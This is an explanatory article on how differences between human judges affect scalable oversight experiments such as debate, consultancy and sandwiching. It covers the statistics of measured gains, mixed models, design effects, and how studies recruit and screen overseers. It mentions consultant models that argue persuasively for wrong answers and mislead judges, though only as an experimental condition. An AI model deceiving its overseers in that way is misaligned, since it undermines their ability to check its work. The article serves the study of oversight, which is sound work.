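# Differences between overseers as an uncontrolled variable in scalable oversight experiments

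## What these experiments measure and where the overseer comes in

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisors cannot reliably check. Developers usually steer a language model by training it on people's ratings of its outputs. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. When they can't, as with a very long proof or a diagnosis outside their field, the training rewards answers that merely look right. An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure that helps someone evaluate a system more capable or better informed than they are, often by having AI systems argue, explain or criticise.

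To test a protocol, researchers pick questions with known answers, find people who don't know those answers, and count how often the people decide correctly with the protocol's help. The person who decides is the overseer, called a "judge" in debate studies and a "rater" in human feedback studies. In many experiments, a weaker AI model stands in for the person. The number of people ranges from ten in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) to 507 in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The main result is usually an average over everyone who took part.

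### One question under each protocol

Carro and colleagues wrote questions about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question is whether United States policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or amounted to exploratory research. The correct answer is that it restricted an existing market. An overseer working alone reads the question and the two answers, then picks one. Unassisted accuracy is how often overseers are right in this condition.

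Sandwiching is an experimental design that Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* and Bowman and colleagues first carried out. The model knows more than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. Here the non-experts would be people with no background in aviation history who question a chat model about the 1970s. They might ask for names and dates, or put each answer to the model in a fresh conversation and look for contradictions, as some of Bowman's participants did. The experts check the result only after the non-experts have finished. In Cotra's full version, the non-experts try to train or align the model so that it handles such questions well by itself. Bowman and colleagues relaxed this requirement. Their participants could only talk to the model, and an answer key replaced the experts.

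*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, in which two equally capable experts or models argue for opposing answers and the overseer decides between them. What the overseer does during the debate depends on the study. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges stated a probability for each answer, read two opening statements, questioned the debaters and revised the probabilities. After each round, the judge either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue. Carro's participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, read a finished transcript with three short turns from each side, and answered again. Being good at asking questions would therefore help an overseer in the first study but not in Carro's, where the debate was already over.

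In consultancy, a single consultant argues without an opponent for an answer that the experimenters assign, and that answer is right half the time. The overseer may therefore hear a fluent case that American policy was all exploratory research, with no opponent to mention the airliners. The overseer has to expose any flaws in the case by asking questions. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's text allowance so that the overseer could receive as much argument per round as in a debate.

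In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend. If it knows the right answer, it will defend that one, and an overseer who simply agrees will be right too. Roger (2024) introduced the term for a setup in which the model is trained to make its justifications convincing. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, use the term without requiring that training, and they regard the chats in Bowman's experiment as close to open consultancy.

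### What a gain compares

Experiments of this kind report a gain:

gain = accuracy with the protocol − accuracy under a comparison condition

Both terms are averages over particular people answering particular questions. The size of the gain implied by a debate accuracy of 78 percent therefore depends on which baseline the experimenters subtract, and how much that choice matters depends on the kind of people they recruited.

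Suppose a model is right on 75 percent of the questions, and two overseers both reach 78 percent accuracy with debate. One overseer agrees with whatever a consultant tells them. The other ignores consultants and answers from their own knowledge, which gets them to 60 percent.

| Overseer | Debate | Consultancy | Open consultancy | Gain over consultancy | Gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
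| Always agrees | 78% | 50% | 75% | 28 points | 3 points |
| Never listens | 78% | 60% | 60% | 18 points | 18 points |

Both columns use the same debates, but debate seems to help the trusting overseer most when the baseline is consultancy and the stubborn overseer most when it is open consultancy.

Each comparison answers a different practical question. Michael and colleagues chose consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings. In this worst case, the model argues for falsehoods as readily as for truths. That case is worth testing, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In their own experiments, with AI judges, debate beat consultancy on every task but had mixed results against judges answering alone. Debate's advantage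 over consultancy can also grow without any improvement in debate, because a consultant who lies more skilfully lowers judges' accuracy under consultancy.

When overseers are more accurate with assistance than without it, the assistance helped them, but they may have added nothing themselves, since a person who copies the answers of a better-informed model also improves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore ask whether a protocol outperforms deferring to the model, which is a much harder test when the model is usually right. Some recent work makes more than one comparison. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with both consultancy and a condition in which an AI judge evaluates the answer without seeing any argument.

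Carro and colleagues measured the gain against each participant's own answer before the debate. They also arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic, and the group's starting accuracy was 41.3 percent, which is below chance. This is a sensible way to study whether debate corrects mistakes, but it makes the size of the gain depend on the mix of participants, because a group that mostly started out right would have had fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that could become wrong.

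### Skill, knowledge and disposition

Overseers can differ in their skill at evaluating arguments, their prior knowledge of the subject, and their attitudes. Experiments often group these differences together as "judge quality", although they affect a gain in different ways.

Skill is the ability to follow an argument, notice that a quotation doesn't support the claim attached to it, or ask the question an evasive consultant doesn't want to answer. Two people who have never heard of Concorde can still differ in skill. Michael and colleagues examined debates that ended in a wrong verdict and found that a common fault was the judge missing a clear argument from the honest debater.

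Domain knowledge affects the result before the protocol begins. Someone who remembers Concorde can reject the exploratory-research answer on sight, and the debate then has little left to add. Knowledge can also be mistaken for skill at evaluating arguments. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman's data and suggested that a simple rule may account for some of the success on factual questions: answer if you know, and otherwise trust the model. People who follow that rule can do better than either they or the model would alone, without evaluating any arguments.

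Disposition covers prior beliefs, trust in AI, diligence and readiness to change one's mind. An overseer who is convinced that supersonic aircraft never existed will lean towards the wrong answer, and may favour evidence in the debate that supports this belief, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and neglect evidence against it. Some experiments are designed to keep prior beliefs out. Michael and colleagues used questions about obscure science fiction stories, so that nearly all judges started close to fifty-fifty, and they note that they did not test debate against strong existing views.

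The boundaries are blurry in practice. A judge who ends a debate one round too early may lack skill or may just be impatient. The distinction still matters when deciding what to do about a weak overseer. Training might improve skill, but a firm false belief calls for different instructions, different questions or a different person.

### Being accurate and being helped

A protocol can help an accurate overseer less than it helps a less accurate one. Suppose debate raises one person's accuracy from 50 to 70 percent and another's from 80 to 85 percent. The second person is more accurate both with and without debate, but the first gains four times as much. Statisticians call variation in the protocol's effect across overseers an overseer-by-protocol interaction.

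It isn't obvious in advance whether a protocol will help weak or strong overseers more. Weak overseers have more room to improve, but an overseer has to be able to follow a debate to benefit from it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses AI judges to compare debate with a procedure in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. The collaborative procedure was 6.3 percent ahead of debate for the weakest judge, and 3.7 and 2.8 percent behind for the two stronger ones. This was for only one pair of consultant models; the second pair showed no significant variation in judge ability. Still, with the first pair, the choice of judge would have determined which protocol looked better to an experimenter who tried only one.

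A study that screens for accurate overseers will usually report higher accuracy, but the gain it reports could be higher or lower.

### Why choosing participants is part of a sandwiching experiment

In a sandwiching experiment, researchers have to make sure that the non-experts cannot already do the task well on their own. In Bowman's description, the non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge that the model has. If they lack nothing, they can do the work themselves, and the experiment no longer resembles the situation it is meant to model, in which people oversee systems that surpass them.

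Bowman and colleagues encountered this problem with five participants on each of two tasks. In each group, one person did far better than the others without any help, scoring 84 percent against an average of 57 on exam questions, and 89 against 49 on reading comprehension under a time limit. Both also beat the model's best result. From other contact with the two, the researchers thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. They dropped both from the results, and acknowledge that this creates a selection effect, because removing such people makes it harder to see cases where the model's assistance fails to help.

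Experimenters can also limit overseers who could otherwise solve the task. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested giving such people too little time or withholding relevant facts. Michael and colleagues withheld facts by letting debaters, but not judges, read the whole story. This puts all the judges in nearly the same state of ignorance, so they differ little in knowledge but can still differ in skill and disposition. Laypeople recruited for a specialist subject can differ in all three. Recruiting them is arguably closer to real oversight, though, where the gap would include reasoning ability as well as access to a document.

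### What the founding texts assumed about the judge

The case for debate rests on a claim about people, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether this holds depends on who is judging. Their formal result doesn't address this dependence, because it replaces the person with an algorithm, H, which takes the question and the debate as input and returns a single bit. If H runs in polynomial time and both debaters play optimally, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who only checks one answer and its supporting evidence can settle problems in the smaller class NP. H is a fixed function without a human judge's prior beliefs or lapses in concentration, and the theorem lets the designer choose it to suit the problem. The one experiment in the paper also used a machine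 as judge, an image classifier.

Irving and colleagues thought the theory indicated a threshold of judge performance above which only the debaters' capacity limits debate, but said that whether humans are above it was an empirical question. Their main worry was belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They wrote that "people may differ in their judging ability" and suggested giving better judges more weight, if they could be identified. They also proposed majority votes, different instructions, training, and avoiding questions that people judge badly.

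A year later Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, turned these remarks into a research programme. They described debate as an amplifier that would extend the reasoning of a strong judge and magnify the biases of a weak one. They called this model only an intuition and noted that the threshold between strong and weak judges could differ widely from question to question. They hoped to find, train or assemble "superjudges", by analogy with "superforecasters", amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals. They asked how good people are at judging by default, whether good judges can be told from bad without an independent source of truth, whether the ability carries over between domains, and whether training improves it. They also separated judging ability from expertise, noting that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

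Irving and Askell saw the ability to select judges as an advantage of alignment research over ordinary social science. Social scientists usually want results that hold for people in everyday life, whereas an AI developer can train its judges and dismiss the poor ones, provided that the filter does not introduce too much bias. Their point is fair if the developer employs the same sort of people as the experiment did. But they also thought that training an advanced system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people, and a workforce that large seems unlikely to consist of superjudges.

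Cotra's proposal focuses less on individuals. It involves a less capable and a more capable set of humans, and the aim is for the first set to reproduce the judgments of the second. Cotra gives crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk as one example of a reference group. Cotra treats differences within a set mainly as a practical matter, listing which judges are selected, how well they are trained and how much practice they have among the low-level details likely to affect whether an approach succeeds. Cotra also suggests that projects will need ways to separate workers' good judgments from noise and mistakes.

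## How differences between overseers affect a measured gain

Researchers measure a gain on a few overseers to learn about many others. Suppose four people judge debates and four others judge consultancies. Repeating the experiment with eight new people would give a different gain even if the questions and transcripts stayed the same, and the size of the difference would depend on how much overseers vary. The number of judgments is a poor guide to that size, since eight people can easily produce 800 judgments.

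Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) illustrate the problem with a test of cat food in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*. A pet-food maker tests two recipes on seven cats for four days each, serving one recipe in the morning and the other in the evening. The cats eat somewhat more of the second recipe, and a standard test that counts all 56 meals gives p = 0.09, weak evidence for that recipe. But some cats eat more than others at every meal, and some prefer one recipe, so 56 meals from seven cats provide less information about cats in general than 56 meals from 56 cats would. Overseers vary in the same two ways, in overall accuracy and in how much a protocol helps them.

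### A model of a correct judgment

A mixed model is a regression that treats the overseers and questions in a study as samples from larger populations. For overseer j answering question i, it can take this form:

log-odds of a correct judgment = β₀ + β₁P + uⱼ + vⱼP + wᵢ

P is 1 when the overseer uses the protocol and 0 in the comparison condition. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of being right, so an accuracy of 50 percent corresponds to log-odds of 0, 75 percent (odds of three to one) to 1.10, and 90 percent to 2.20. Analysts use this scale because log-odds have no limits, whereas accuracy can't go below 0 or above 100 percent.

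- β₀ is the log-odds for an average overseer on an average question without the protocol.
- β₁ is the protocol effect, meaning how much the protocol adds for an average overseer.
- uⱼ is the overseer intercept. It is positive for someone who is more accurate than average without the protocol.
- wᵢ is the question intercept, which is positive for an easy question.
- vⱼ is the overseer-specific protocol effect, or how much more the protocol helps this person than it helps the average overseer. Its variation is the overseer-by-protocol interaction.

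The fitting software estimates how widely each of the last three terms varies, and these estimates are the variance components. It can also estimate a correlation between uⱼ and vⱼ, which would be negative if the protocol helped weak overseers most.

Michael and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, without the question term, to check their main result. Their simple test had treated every judgment as independent and found a difference between human debate and human consultancy (p = 0.04). In the mixed model, an average judge's accuracy was about 86 percent in debate (log-odds of 1.8) and 75 percent in consultancy (0.7 lower in log-odds). The p-value rose to 0.0487. The estimated standard deviation between judges in debate was about 0.45 in log-odds, or roughly 8 percentage points for a group whose average accuracy is 75 percent.

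### Why more questions cannot replace overseers

Suppose an experiment has a protocol arm and a comparison arm, with four overseers in each. Each overseer answers 100 questions drawn at random from a large pool. Mean accuracy is 75 percent. The true standard deviation between overseers, meaning the spread that would remain if everyone answered an unlimited number of questions, is 8 points.

An arm's average can be off because of which four people it contains and because of luck on individual judgments. With accuracy written as a proportion, the two sources add up like this:

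variance of an arm's mean = 0.08²/4 + 0.181/400 = 0.00160 + 0.00045 = 0.00205

The variance of a single right-or-wrong judgment is 0.75 × 0.25, and subtracting the 0.08² that comes from differences between overseers leaves 0.181. The difference between the two arms' means has twice the variance of one arm's mean, or 0.0041, so its standard error is about 6.4 points. An analyst who treats all 800 judgments as independent would calculate a standard error of √(2 × 0.1875/400), or 3.1 points.

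If the measured gain is 10 points, a standard error of 3.1 makes it look almost certain to be real. With a standard error of 6.4, the gain is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, and a t-test on the eight overseers' scores would give a p-value of around 0.17. If the protocol had no effect, an analyst who used 3.1 would still find a significant difference about a third of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

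Adding questions reduces only the smaller part of the variance. Even with unlimited questions, the standard error would still be 5.7 points, because the study would include only the same eight people.

| Overseers per arm | Questions each | Judgments per arm | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 6.4 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5.7 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 3.5 points |
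| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.2 points |

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses the same thing as a single number. It is the share of the total variance that lies between overseers, here 0.0064/0.1875 = 0.034, and it also equals the correlation between two judgments by the same person. The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

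where m is the number of judgments per overseer. With 100 judgments each, it is 1 + 99 × 0.034, or about 4.4. The 400 judgments in an arm are therefore worth about 91 independent ones, and the standard error is √4.4, or 2.1, times the naive figure. An ICC of 3 percent sounds negligible, and with four questions per person it nearly is, because the design effect is then only 1.1.

The same arithmetic applies whenever judgments come in groups. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones when they account for repeated sampling of the same test item. A factor of three corresponds to a design effect of nine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting intraclass correlations for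 such designs, along with the variance of individual effects, here the variation in how much a protocol helps each person.

### Questions are a sample too

Psychologists long treated the people in an experiment as a sample and the materials as fixed. Clark (1973) objected that words and sentences differ from one another, as people do, so a result might hold only for the words the experimenter chose. As Barr and colleagues recount, psycholinguists then began to demand evidence that findings held beyond the materials tested. They first ran separate tests over people and over items, and later adopted models that account for variation in both at once. Statisticians call a design "crossed" when the same people answer the same questions.

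People and items can be treated as random effects even if they were not drawn strictly at random. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that this is because the researcher could have chosen others. The same paper cites work by Judd and colleagues showing that when analysts ignore variation between items, the rate of false positives can climb towards 100 percent as a study adds participants. This happens because adding participants gives a more precise estimate of a difference that comes from a quirk of the materials.

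A large group of overseers can't make up for a small set of questions. In one set of simulations in *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024), a study with 45 online participants and 90 items had more than an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. With 20 items, the chance stayed below 60 percent even with 96 participants. More generally, the number of items and the variance between them limit power even with infinitely many people (*Power contours*, 2019). The limit depends on the number of different questions in the whole study, so no overseer has to answer all of them. In one experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave each of their 192 participants only four questions, but drew them from a pool of 192.

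*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real ratings to simulate two AI models, one of them with 30 percent of its responses altered at random, and measured how easily a statistical test could tell the two apart. One dataset contained 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 raters had judged. With 5,000 ratings, a comparison of accuracy gave a p-value of 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation, and 0.045 when it kept the same raters throughout. In another dataset, groups of raters had judged social media comments in batches of 20. Keeping those batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The raters judged safety and toxicity, which are more subjective than questions with known answers, so the size of the effect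 may not carry over to oversight experiments.

### One condition each, or both

The four-overseer example gave each person one condition. Suppose the same eight people each judge 50 questions with the protocol and 50 without it. A skilled overseer now raises both averages, and the skill cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. In the model, uⱼ drops out of the gain. The individual protocol effect, vⱼ, stays in, because someone whom debate helps unusually much still raises the average gain. If individual gains have a true standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error is

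√(0.05²/8 + 2 × 0.181/400) = 0.035

or 3.5 points, compared with 6.4 for the same number of people and judgments in separate arms. If the protocol helped everyone equally, it would be 3.0.

Researchers can control for question difficulty by showing half the overseers question A with debate and question B with consultancy, and doing the reverse for the other half.

| Design | What cancels out of the gain | What still adds error |
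|---|---|---|
| One condition per overseer, different questions in each arm | Nothing | Skill, question difficulty, individual protocol effects |
| One condition per overseer, same questions in both arms | Question difficulty | Skill, individual protocol effects |
| Both conditions per overseer, different questions in each | Skill | Question difficulty, individual protocol effects |
| Both conditions per overseer, questions swapped between halves of the group | Skill and question difficulty | Individual protocol effects |

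Luck on single judgments remains in every design, as does any tendency of the protocol to work better on some questions than on others.

Putting overseers in separate arms also makes it impossible to measure how much the gain varies from person to person. If an overseer scores 90 percent with debate and never tries consultancy, we can't tell whether that person is a good judge or benefits unusually from debate. Barr and colleagues state formally that when each person belongs to one treatment group, no amount of data from the experiment can identify a person-specific treatment effect. To find out whether a protocol helps some overseers more than others, a researcher needs several judgments from each person under each condition.

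A researcher can instead compare groups, for example by asking whether experts gain more than novices. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that testing an interaction takes about four times the sample needed for a main effect. Each group's gain is estimated from half the people, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one gain from the other doubles the variance again. The standard error is therefore twice as large, and halving it takes four times as many people. This assumes that the difference between the groups is as big as the average gain. Detecting a difference half that size would take sixteen times the sample needed for the main effect.

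When each overseer works under both conditions, they can't judge the same question twice as if it were new, and experience with one condition may change their behaviour in the other. Someone who has just watched debaters expose each other's misquotations may become more suspicious of a lone consultant. Alternating the order of the conditions helps, but it doesn't remove a carry-over effect that is stronger in one direction. Some experiments ask for an answer before and after the protocol, which cancels differences in overseer skill and question difficulty because the person and the question stay the same. However, the measured gain then includes any improvement that comes merely from thinking about the question a second time.

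### Unequal arms and ceilings

Random assignment makes two arms equal on average over many experiments, but the arms can still differ substantially in a single small one. If overseers' underlying skill has a standard deviation of 8 points and each arm has four overseers, the arms' average skill will differ by 5 points or more over a third of the time. Researchers can reduce this difference by measuring relevant traits first and randomising within groups of similar people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends doing so for expertise and familiarity with AI in any study with fewer than 500 participants.

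Judges in different arms can also come to differ over the course of a study. Michael and colleagues collected data from February to August 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June, and participants joined and left in between, so the mix of judges differed between conditions. Their experience differed too. When regular feedback sessions began, participants were already practised at human debates but were still learning how to handle consultants. The mixed model adjusts for who the judges were but has no term for practice, which could account for some of debate's advantage.

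Unequal workloads also make a pooled average more sensitive to differences between overseers. If one of four overseers makes half the judgments in an arm and the others make 20, 15 and 15 percent, the average is about as exposed to those differences as an average over three overseers with equal workloads. The analyst can instead weight each person equally. In its main analysis, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly averages within each scientific paper first, so that a paper with many review comments counts no more than one with few. The drawback of weighting overseers equally is that someone with only a few judgments adds a noisy score.

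A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so high that there is little room to improve. Suppose a protocol adds 0.7 to everyone's log-odds. An overseer who starts at 50 percent gains 17 points, one who starts at 75 percent gains 11, and one who starts at 90 percent gains only 5. In percentage points the protocol seems to help weak overseers much more, even though vⱼ is zero for all of them. Before concluding that overseers respond differently, an analyst should check whether the difference remains on the log-odds scale. The two overseers described earlier, who went from 50 to 70 percent and from 80 to 85, still differ on that scale, with gains of 0.85 and 0.35.

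The right scale depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know how many errors a protocol would prevent needs percentage points. Log-odds are better for judging whether people use the protocol differently.

The real ceiling may be below 100 percent. Michael and colleagues estimated the ceiling in their experiment at 92.5 percent, because some of the supposedly correct answers were wrong or arguable. Scores near a ceiling also bunch together, which makes overseers look more alike than they are. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) shows this with AI models in place of people. On one of its measures, ratings distinguished the models poorly, with a reliability of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper attributes this to nearly all the models scoring close to the maximum, not to disagreement among the raters.

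### How far chance spreads the scores of equal overseers

Equally accurate overseers will still get different scores. If each has a true accuracy of 75 percent, the standard deviation of their observed scores is √(0.1875/m), where m is again the number of questions each person answers. This is about 4 percentage points with 100 questions, 10 with 20, and 22 with four. Among ten such overseers who answer 20 questions each, the best and worst scores will typically be about 30 points apart.

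Michael and colleagues report that their top two judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. If each judged 18, a judge with the group's average accuracy of 84 percent would have about a 4 percent chance of a perfect record. Two such records suggest real skill, but these were the best two of as many as 19 people, which weakens the evidence.

To estimate the true spread between overseers, an analyst subtracts the variance expected from chance from the variance in their observed scores. In the four-overseer example, the observed scores would have a standard deviation of about 9.1 points, and removing the variance due to chance leaves the true standard deviation of 8. This estimate is unreliable with few overseers. With four overseers and 20 questions each, it would be zero or less nearly four times in ten, even if the true spread were 8 points.

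A negative estimate of the variance between overseers doesn't show that they are alike. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) splits the variance in AI models' stated preferences into its sources. It sets negative estimates to zero and lists them, on the grounds that the design could not separate those sources from noise. It also argues that readers can't interpret a share of variance until they know what the same method produces when no effect exists. For oversight experiments, a researcher can simulate equally good overseers, give them the same numbers of questions as in the study, and compare the spread in their results with the spread the study found.

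Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, provides a systematic method for these calculations. An analyst divides the variation in scores among people, tasks, raters and their combinations, then predicts how precise a different design would be. The analyst first has to decide what the scores are meant to compare. Differences between people are what an exam is meant to measure, but they are noise in most oversight experiments, which aim to compare protocols.

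The two aims call for different designs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of a test with k times as many items:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of the original test. If that test is a single question, ρ is the ICC and the denominator is the design effect. With an ICC of 0.034, reliability is 0.12 after four questions, 0.41 after 20 and 0.78 after 100. Asking each person more questions therefore helps a lot with identifying good judges but only a little with measuring a protocol's effect.

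Low reliability also means that top scorers tend to score closer to the average when retested. If an overseer scores 95 percent on 20 questions in a group that averages 75 percent, the best guess at that person's true accuracy is about 83 percent. The formula may still be too optimistic when the questions are of different kinds. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites research on performance tests in which people's scores depended heavily on which tasks they received.

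*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) separates errors that shift everyone's scores up or down from errors that change the ranking. Similarly, unusually strong overseers can raise measured accuracy in both conditions without changing their order, so a study may compare protocols well but overstate the accuracy that either would achieve elsewhere. According to *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), earlier work on essay scoring established that reliability depends on the design and the population as well as the test. A variance component estimated on competitive debaters may therefore be wrong for crowd workers.

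### When a simple analysis is the better one

The full mixed model can be hard to fit to a small dataset. Recchia and colleagues preregistered models with random effects for participants and questions, plus fixed effects for numeracy, a reasoning test, topic and incentives. Some of these models failed to converge, which means the software found no stable solution. Others gave a singular fit, which usually means the software estimated some variance as zero. The researchers also reported simpler models without the extra terms. Leaving out those terms probably did little harm in their case, since each person answered only four questions, but doing the same in a study with four people and 100 questions each would halve the standard error.

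Statisticians disagree about how many random effects to include. Barr and colleagues recommend including every one that the design allows, including the individual treatment effect when each person experiences both conditions. In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015), Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues reply that such models can miss real effects. They simulated reaction-time experiments with 50 people and 20 items and found that power fell as they added terms for variation that the data did not contain. They propose starting with the full model and removing terms until the fit gets significantly worse.

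Barr and colleagues object that a small study is unlikely to detect a variance component, so this procedure will also discard real variation. The objection seems decisive for most oversight experiments with human overseers. A dataset with eight overseers can hardly ever show that they respond differently to a protocol, and dropping the term for this variation amounts to assuming that they don't.

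A simpler alternative is to calculate one number per overseer and run a t-test on those numbers. The number is each person's accuracy if the study has separate arms, or each person's gain if everyone does both conditions. The spread of the numbers already includes differences between people, and the calculation always gives an answer. Barr and colleagues found that mixed models with intercepts but no individual treatment effects often generalised worse than a simple test over people when people varied in their response. The t-test doesn't account for the sampling of questions, so researchers should repeat it with one number per question. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* similarly uses paired comparisons of averages for its main result and a mixed model as a check.

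Another simple check is to leave out one person at a time. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) had four raters score an AI system and human clinicians on 58 simulated cases. The AI system led by 1.35 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 1.54), and the lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 whichever rater the researchers removed, so no single rater produced the result. But these figures imply individual leads of roughly 0.6, 1.3, 1.3 and 2.1 points, and a t-test on those four numbers gives an interval of about 0.4 to 2.3. The AI system still comes out ahead, though the size of its lead with other raters is much less certain.

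*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for studies of how much AI helps people with laboratory work. Based on a trial of a protocol with volunteers, it concludes that these studies should instead describe in detail how people use the system. This is a reasonable aim for a study of behaviour, and with eight overseers a detailed description may well be more informative than a p-value. But a researcher who reports a gain of 10 points still needs to say how uncertain it is. Readers can estimate this themselves if the data identify which overseer made each judgment, though Pandita and colleagues note that public datasets often omit this.

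## How studies recruit, screen and train their overseers

The average result in an oversight experiment covers only the people who saw the job posting, passed any screening test and finished the study. Each step can remove people who would have judged differently, so a study's methods section helps show which overseers its result describes.

Hiring channels differ in how well researchers get to know the people they hire. Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific are websites where people sign up to do short paid tasks, often without exchanging a message with the researcher. Clients on Upwork hire individual freelancers. Surge AI and Pareto are companies that find and vet workers for AI projects.

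*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to answer a question about a story with the help of one argument for each answer. For a sequel with counter-arguments, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), much the same team hired people through Upwork. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used people hired through Pareto to judge debates between language models. Researchers at New York University (NYU) later rehired five of those people for two small pilots, in which judges who couldn't program judged what code would output.

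| Study | Hired through | Overseers | Entry requirements and exclusions | Training and feedback | Pay and bonuses | Results per overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Surge AI | 10 | Vetting by Surge; top scorer on each task removed | Training by Surge; correct answer shown after each question | At least $20 an hour, no accuracy bonus | Only that all exceeded 71% with the model's help |
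| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Mechanical Turk | 194 | Catch trials | Correct answer shown after each question | $0.15 a question, plus $0.40 if right | Only the link between speed and accuracy |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Upwork | 32, cut to 16 | Top half in a pilot | The pilot itself | Incentives to abstain when unsure | Averages |
| Michael and colleagues | NYU | 19 | 15 had debated competitively | Correct answer shown after each debate; group feedback sessions | Hourly pay whatever the score; leaderboards | Partly |
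| Khan and colleagues | Pareto | 30, cut to 21 | Fluent English, strong reasoning; removal for low agreement or poor explanations | One week with answers shown, then weeks of practice without | $35 an hour | Plot with a point for each judge |
| NYU coding pilots | Pareto | 5 | No programming experience; earlier work for Khan | Short instructions | – | Yes, in the first pilot |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Prolific | 192 | 97% approval rate; removal for haste or failed comprehension questions | Tutorial, median 18 minutes | £18.16, plus a possible £6 | Averages |
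| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Upwork | 106, plus 10 without AI help | Satisfactory trial task | Written instructions | $840 to $940 in the first wave; $860 plus $15 per correct answer in the second | Averages |

### Approval ratings and attention checks

Recchia and colleagues' first study required a Prolific approval rate of at least 97 percent, meaning that researchers had accepted at least that share of a person's past submissions. Many tasks on such sites are surveys without right answers, so a high rate mostly indicates that a person follows instructions and is weak evidence of skill at weighing arguments.

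Recchia and colleagues also removed anyone who got more than three comprehension questions wrong or spent less than two minutes per question on average. They recruited replacements until they had 192 people. These rules exclude people who click through at random. They probably also exclude some who tried but found the instructions hard, and those people may be the ones a fluent AI misleads most easily.

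The time rule could also make the two groups in the experiment less alike. Recchia and colleagues applied it to time spent during the experiment, when half the participants had two extra arguments to read. A hasty person was more likely to fall below two minutes in the group without the arguments, so the people who remained in that group could have been slightly more careful on average. The median time was about seven minutes per question, which suggests that the effect was small. Researchers can avoid it by screening people before assigning them to groups.

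### Selecting the better judges

In their two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues gave 32 people a pilot task and kept the 16 who did best. Screening like this changes a group less than the pilot scores suggest. Suppose a pilot has 20 questions and the true standard deviation between judges is 8 points, as in the earlier examples. The top half will score about 10 points above the whole group's average in the pilot but only about 4 points above it in later work, because some of them were lucky in the pilot. The true standard deviation among the judges who are kept will still be about 7 points.

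The choice of what to test can matter more. Parrish and colleagues ranked people by their accuracy after looking at the story itself for up to five minutes. This favours quick readers, who can find the answer in the text and least need the arguments, which may be partly why the study found that the arguments didn't help. Parrish and colleagues would probably have ranked the apparent speed-reader whom Bowman and colleagues removed near the top.

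Khan and colleagues wanted to select judges without using an answer key, since real overseers won't have one. They removed the quarter of workers who agreed least with the consensus, along with anyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality. They later found that ranking the workers by agreement or by accuracy gave very similar results.

This method works when most judges are usually right. When a question misleads most people, the method penalises the few who answer correctly, so a developer who relied on it for topics where misconceptions are common could dismiss the best overseers.

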